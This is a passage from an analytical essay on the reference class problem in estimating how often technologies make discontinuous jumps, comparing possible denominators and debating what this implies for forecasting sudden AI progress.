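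The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that a probability is always relative to some description of the case, much as a speed is relative to a frame of reference. This view fits the surveys well, because a rate for bridge spans and a rate for chess programs don't contradict each other. But as Hájek conceded, it gives no way to choose which description to rely on when deciding how to act.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. The component catalogue is large enough for such methods, because researchers can group its thousands of capability-years in different ways, forecast later years and see which grouping works best. The arrival of human-level AI is an individual case. A method that forecasts components well may still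 be wrong for it, and because it will happen only once, researchers could not use the error to improve a later forecast of it.

### Possible denominators

A useful denominator should meet four criteria, and no candidate does well on all of them. Researchers should be able to list its items before they look for jumps, splitting one item into several should not change the rate much, data should be available for the items, and the items should suit the question.

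| Denominator | Listed in advance? | Survives splitting? | Has data? | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | No | Mostly | Only where somebody looked | How often does a jump happen anywhere? |
| Basic functions | Yes | Partly | For some functions | How smooth is progress in broad human abilities? |
| Patent domains | Yes | Mostly | For about 30 of 1,757 | How often do patented technologies jump? |
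| Product catalogues | Yes | Partly | Yes | How often do established products jump? |
| Metrics weighted by economic value | Partly | Yes | Rarely | How often do jumps affect the economy? |
| Metrics people try hard to improve | Partly | No | Rarely | How often do fields like AI jump? |

Counting jumps by event avoids duplicates, but events make a poor denominator because a development enters AI Impacts' count only when somebody finds a jump in it. Calculating a rate per event would also require counting all the developments that made no jump, including ordinary bridges and slightly better explosives.

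#### Basic functions

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, one of the researchers behind the patent domains, proposed following broad functions instead of particular devices. In 2006 they traced progress in storing, transporting and transforming information over more than a century, and later extended the approach to energy. They found that progress in the information functions was generally continuous, whichever device was leading at the time. Applying the same three operations to matter as well would give nine functions, few enough to agree on in advance.

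Each function still needs a metric, and the answer can depend on the metric chosen. The speed of a short message across the Atlantic and the total capacity of the cables beneath it both measure the transport of information. The speed jumped twice, while Grace describes the growth in capacity as pretty smooth. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power by weight, but she found they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

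Some trends, such as deaths from syphilis, have no obvious place in the grid. The grid's nine functions are also too few to measure a low rate of large jumps. Even if none of them had a large jump, the true share could be as high as 28 per cent.

#### Patent domains and product catalogues

The patent domains are the best existing frame for a broad random sample. A team could draw 100 of the 1,757 domains at random, choose a metric for each before looking at any data, and search for performance records. If ten of the 100 had a large robust jump, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of domains with such jumps would be about 5 to 18 per cent, which is narrower than any interval the present surveys support.

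Even then, many of the chosen domains would have no records, and dropping them would bring back selection by available data. The team would also have to choose a metric to represent each domain. Choosing it in advance would prevent anybody from picking the one that jumped, but another team could choose different, equally sensible metrics and get a different rate.

Catalogues largely avoid this second problem because manufacturers have already decided which attributes to publish, but manufacturers sometimes publish almost the same attribute twice. For example, the capabilities in M'Hamdi and Jeong include both the maximum average current and the maximum root-mean-square current of silicon-controlled rectifier modules, a type of power switch. For a given shape of current, one is a fixed multiple of the other, so someone counting jumps would probably want only one of them, though a buyer may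 want both.

#### Weighting by economic value

Weighting each metric by the money at stake would solve the splitting problem. In the earlier example of ten trends with two jumps, replacing one jumpy trend with five related ones raised the rate from 20 to 43 per cent. If the five shared the weight of the trend they replaced, the rate would stay at 20 per cent, and the same would hold for any number of replacements. The marshmallow unicorns would have almost no effect on the rate, because people spend little on them.

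The rate then depends on when the researcher measures the value. Suppose ten metrics each belong to a market worth $10 billion, one of them jumps, and its market grows to $100 billion. The metric that jumped gets 10 per cent of the weight if the researcher uses values from before the jump, and 53 per cent if they use values from afterwards. Later values favour jumps that succeeded, while earlier ones give almost no weight to a technology that has yet to find buyers.

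Researchers would also have to divide a product's value among its metrics, such as the speed, safety and comfort of a car. Technical metrics weighted by value would still not be measures of value, which may behave differently. In the gun example, AI Impacts argues that manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach 500 metres a second. Buyers would then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed could jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and doesn't know how well evidence supports it, though nuclear weapons fit it.

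### Metrics that people try hard to improve

For AI, the most promising way to narrow the set is to count only trends that people put a lot of effort into improving. Shah and colleagues restrict their claim that jumps are rare to these "highly optimized domains". They say that in 2025 AI companies were spending billions of dollars a year on general AI abilities and employing thousands of researchers. If heavily optimised metrics rarely jump, the history of neglected metrics matters much less for AI.

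One part of their argument is that good and bad luck partly cancel out across many streams of research. How much they cancel depends on how independent the streams are. If n equal streams have an average correlation ρ, the spread of their average, relative to the spread of a single stream, is

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 100 independent streams, the spread falls to 10 per cent of that of one stream, but if the streams have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, it falls only to 51 per cent. Shah and colleagues expect the streams to be "at least partially decorrelated", which is compatible with either figure. The second figure may be closer for AI researchers who all train similar models on similar chips.

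The other part, that a breakthrough in one stream leaves the rest as bottlenecks, holds only while several bottlenecks remain. Suppose a job requires both planning and coding, and a system is only as good at the job as it is at the weaker of the two. If coding has risen gradually to 100 while planning has stayed at 10, a breakthrough that takes planning to 100 would improve performance tenfold at once. Heavy effort makes such a jump less likely, since researchers who can see the last bottleneck will work on it and probably widen it gradually, but it doesn't rule the jump out.

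Shah and colleagues add that researchers pick the easiest discoveries first, so a single insight that transforms even one stream becomes harder to find. The exception is a large enough change of paradigm, which could create new problems with a different rate of progress. They also accept that a radically different way of training models could bring a sudden improvement without a change of paradigm, though they think this is unlikely. Their argument therefore applies to a field that keeps working roughly as it does now.

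#### Does effort really make jumps rarer?

Shah and colleagues describe the AI Impacts survey as a search for rapid progress on metrics that people were optimising for, but the survey's selection rules do not guarantee this. The researchers left out metrics far from anyone's concern, but they did not require that people had put heavy effort into the remaining ones, or measure how much effort they had put in. Grace says the group had not answered whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them.

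Some of the large jumps fit the theory. The Paris Gun shot 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. She suspects that the altitude record depended less on technical progress than on changing demand for things only loosely related to height. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built largely because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea, and its owners never filled its holds.

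Other jumps fit less well. Shipping companies had competed for decades for the Blue Riband, the title held by the fastest Atlantic liner. Their effort made liners steadily faster, but the record for crossing the Atlantic still jumped when aircraft gained enough range. Since 1911, physicists had been finding superconductors that worked at higher temperatures, and many thought a 1957 theory ruled out any above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 they found one that worked above 90 kelvin. The theory may have discouraged people from looking, in which case the effort was lower than the size of the field suggests.

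A modest test is possible with existing data. People who don't know which of the 38 trends jumped could rate how hard anybody was trying to improve each metric, using only facts from before any jump. Researchers could then compare the half of the trends with the most effort with the half with the least. The survey is small for this purpose, so even if effort made no difference, the 12 trends with large robust jumps would split nine to three or more unevenly about 8 per cent of the time, and ten to two or more unevenly about 1 per cent of the time. Because some of the trends overlap, even a ten-to-two split would be weaker evidence than it looks.

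A list of heavily optimised metrics would also depend on how finely each field is divided. Suppose a metric qualifies if people spend at least $1 billion a year on improving it. A field with $1 billion a year of research qualifies as a whole, but if it is split into five abilities with $200 million each, none of them qualifies. Some research improves all five at once, so there may be no correct way to divide the money. This matters for AI, where billions go into general ability and very little may go into any particular skill.

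### Which abilities matter in AI

A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* objected to judging AI by a single measure. GPT-3, the commenter argued, might have been exactly on trend in how well it predicted text and still have been a jump in reasoning, common sense, writing or programming. The commenter thought that no single dimension was the only one that mattered, and that a jump in any "strategically significant" dimension would count, but did not think GPT-3 had made such a jump.

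If this is right, the relevant set of metrics grows again. Suppose each of the four abilities had a 5 per cent chance of a jump. The chance of a jump in at least one would be 5 per cent if they always jumped together and 19 per cent if they were independent. The figure for independent abilities would rise as more were added to the list.

Shah and colleagues reply that a sudden gain in one ability is usually not very dangerous. The harms they worry about most involve carrying out complex plans, and a model that suddenly excels at one part of a plan will still fail at the others. They therefore care about jumps in general ability. They also report that a literature search found only a few tasks on which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step of scaling. GPT-3 did so on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 did so on a test whose designers had chosen it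 because larger models tended to do worse on it. Training each model took roughly ten times as much computing power as training its predecessor.

"Only a few" is again a count without a denominator, since Shah and colleagues don't say how many tasks the literature covered. Smooth progress on broad tests can also be hard to forecast. In one study they cite, extrapolating average scores through a tenfold increase in computing power produced errors of up to 20 percentage points.

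Whether progress appears to jump also depends on the metric. Shah and colleagues cite Schaeffer and others (2023), who found that most apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks came from scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. With a rule that gives partial credit, progress looked smoother and more predictable. But Shah and colleagues doubt that this supports their assumption, because people often care whether an answer is right, not how close it came. They also suspect hindsight, since researchers may look for a smooth metric only after seeing a jump in the natural one.

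A different commenter on Sempere's post thought this made the debate nearly useless. With enough searching, people can find some variable that rose smoothly before almost any event, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. The claim that a jump in any significant dimension would count has the opposite weakness, since a long enough search will also find some dimension that jumped.

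Shah and colleagues are right only if serious harm requires a combination of abilities, so that a model that suddenly improves at one is still limited by the others. This is most plausible when the model acts alone. When a person misuses a model, the person can supply whatever the model lacks, so a jump in one skill may be enough to cause serious harm. Their own plan includes better detection of misuse in response to models' growing skill at cyberattacks, which is a fairly narrow ability.

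The commenter is right only if several abilities each matter on their own and their jumps are at least partly independent. Somebody also has to name the abilities in advance, because otherwise the list can grow to include whatever jumps.

The two sides are closer than they seem on expert-level skill at AI research. Shah and colleagues single out this ability as a threshold because a model that reached it could speed up AI research. They see a significant chance that the resulting acceleration would be a large jump relative to calendar time, but they still call it continuous because research effort would also have risen. Whether it counts as a jump therefore depends on whether one measures progress per year or per unit of research effort.

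Years can also be a misleading unit in a field that moves this fast. During the same discussion in 2020, a commenter imagined a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, five years old and about to finish. It would have cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power fast enough to close that gap in slightly under four years. A sudden 10,000-fold increase would therefore have fallen short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

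The commenter who found the debate nearly useless proposed asking instead whether a development was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships grew gradually, but the commenter asked whether that progress was continuous for the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that radar meets this standard, since it sharply reduced the effectiveness of German submarines. The proposal is closer to what people worry about with AI, which is how much time they would have to react. But it makes a list of trends even harder to define, because a trend that is smooth for the engineers who produce it can be a jump for everybody else.
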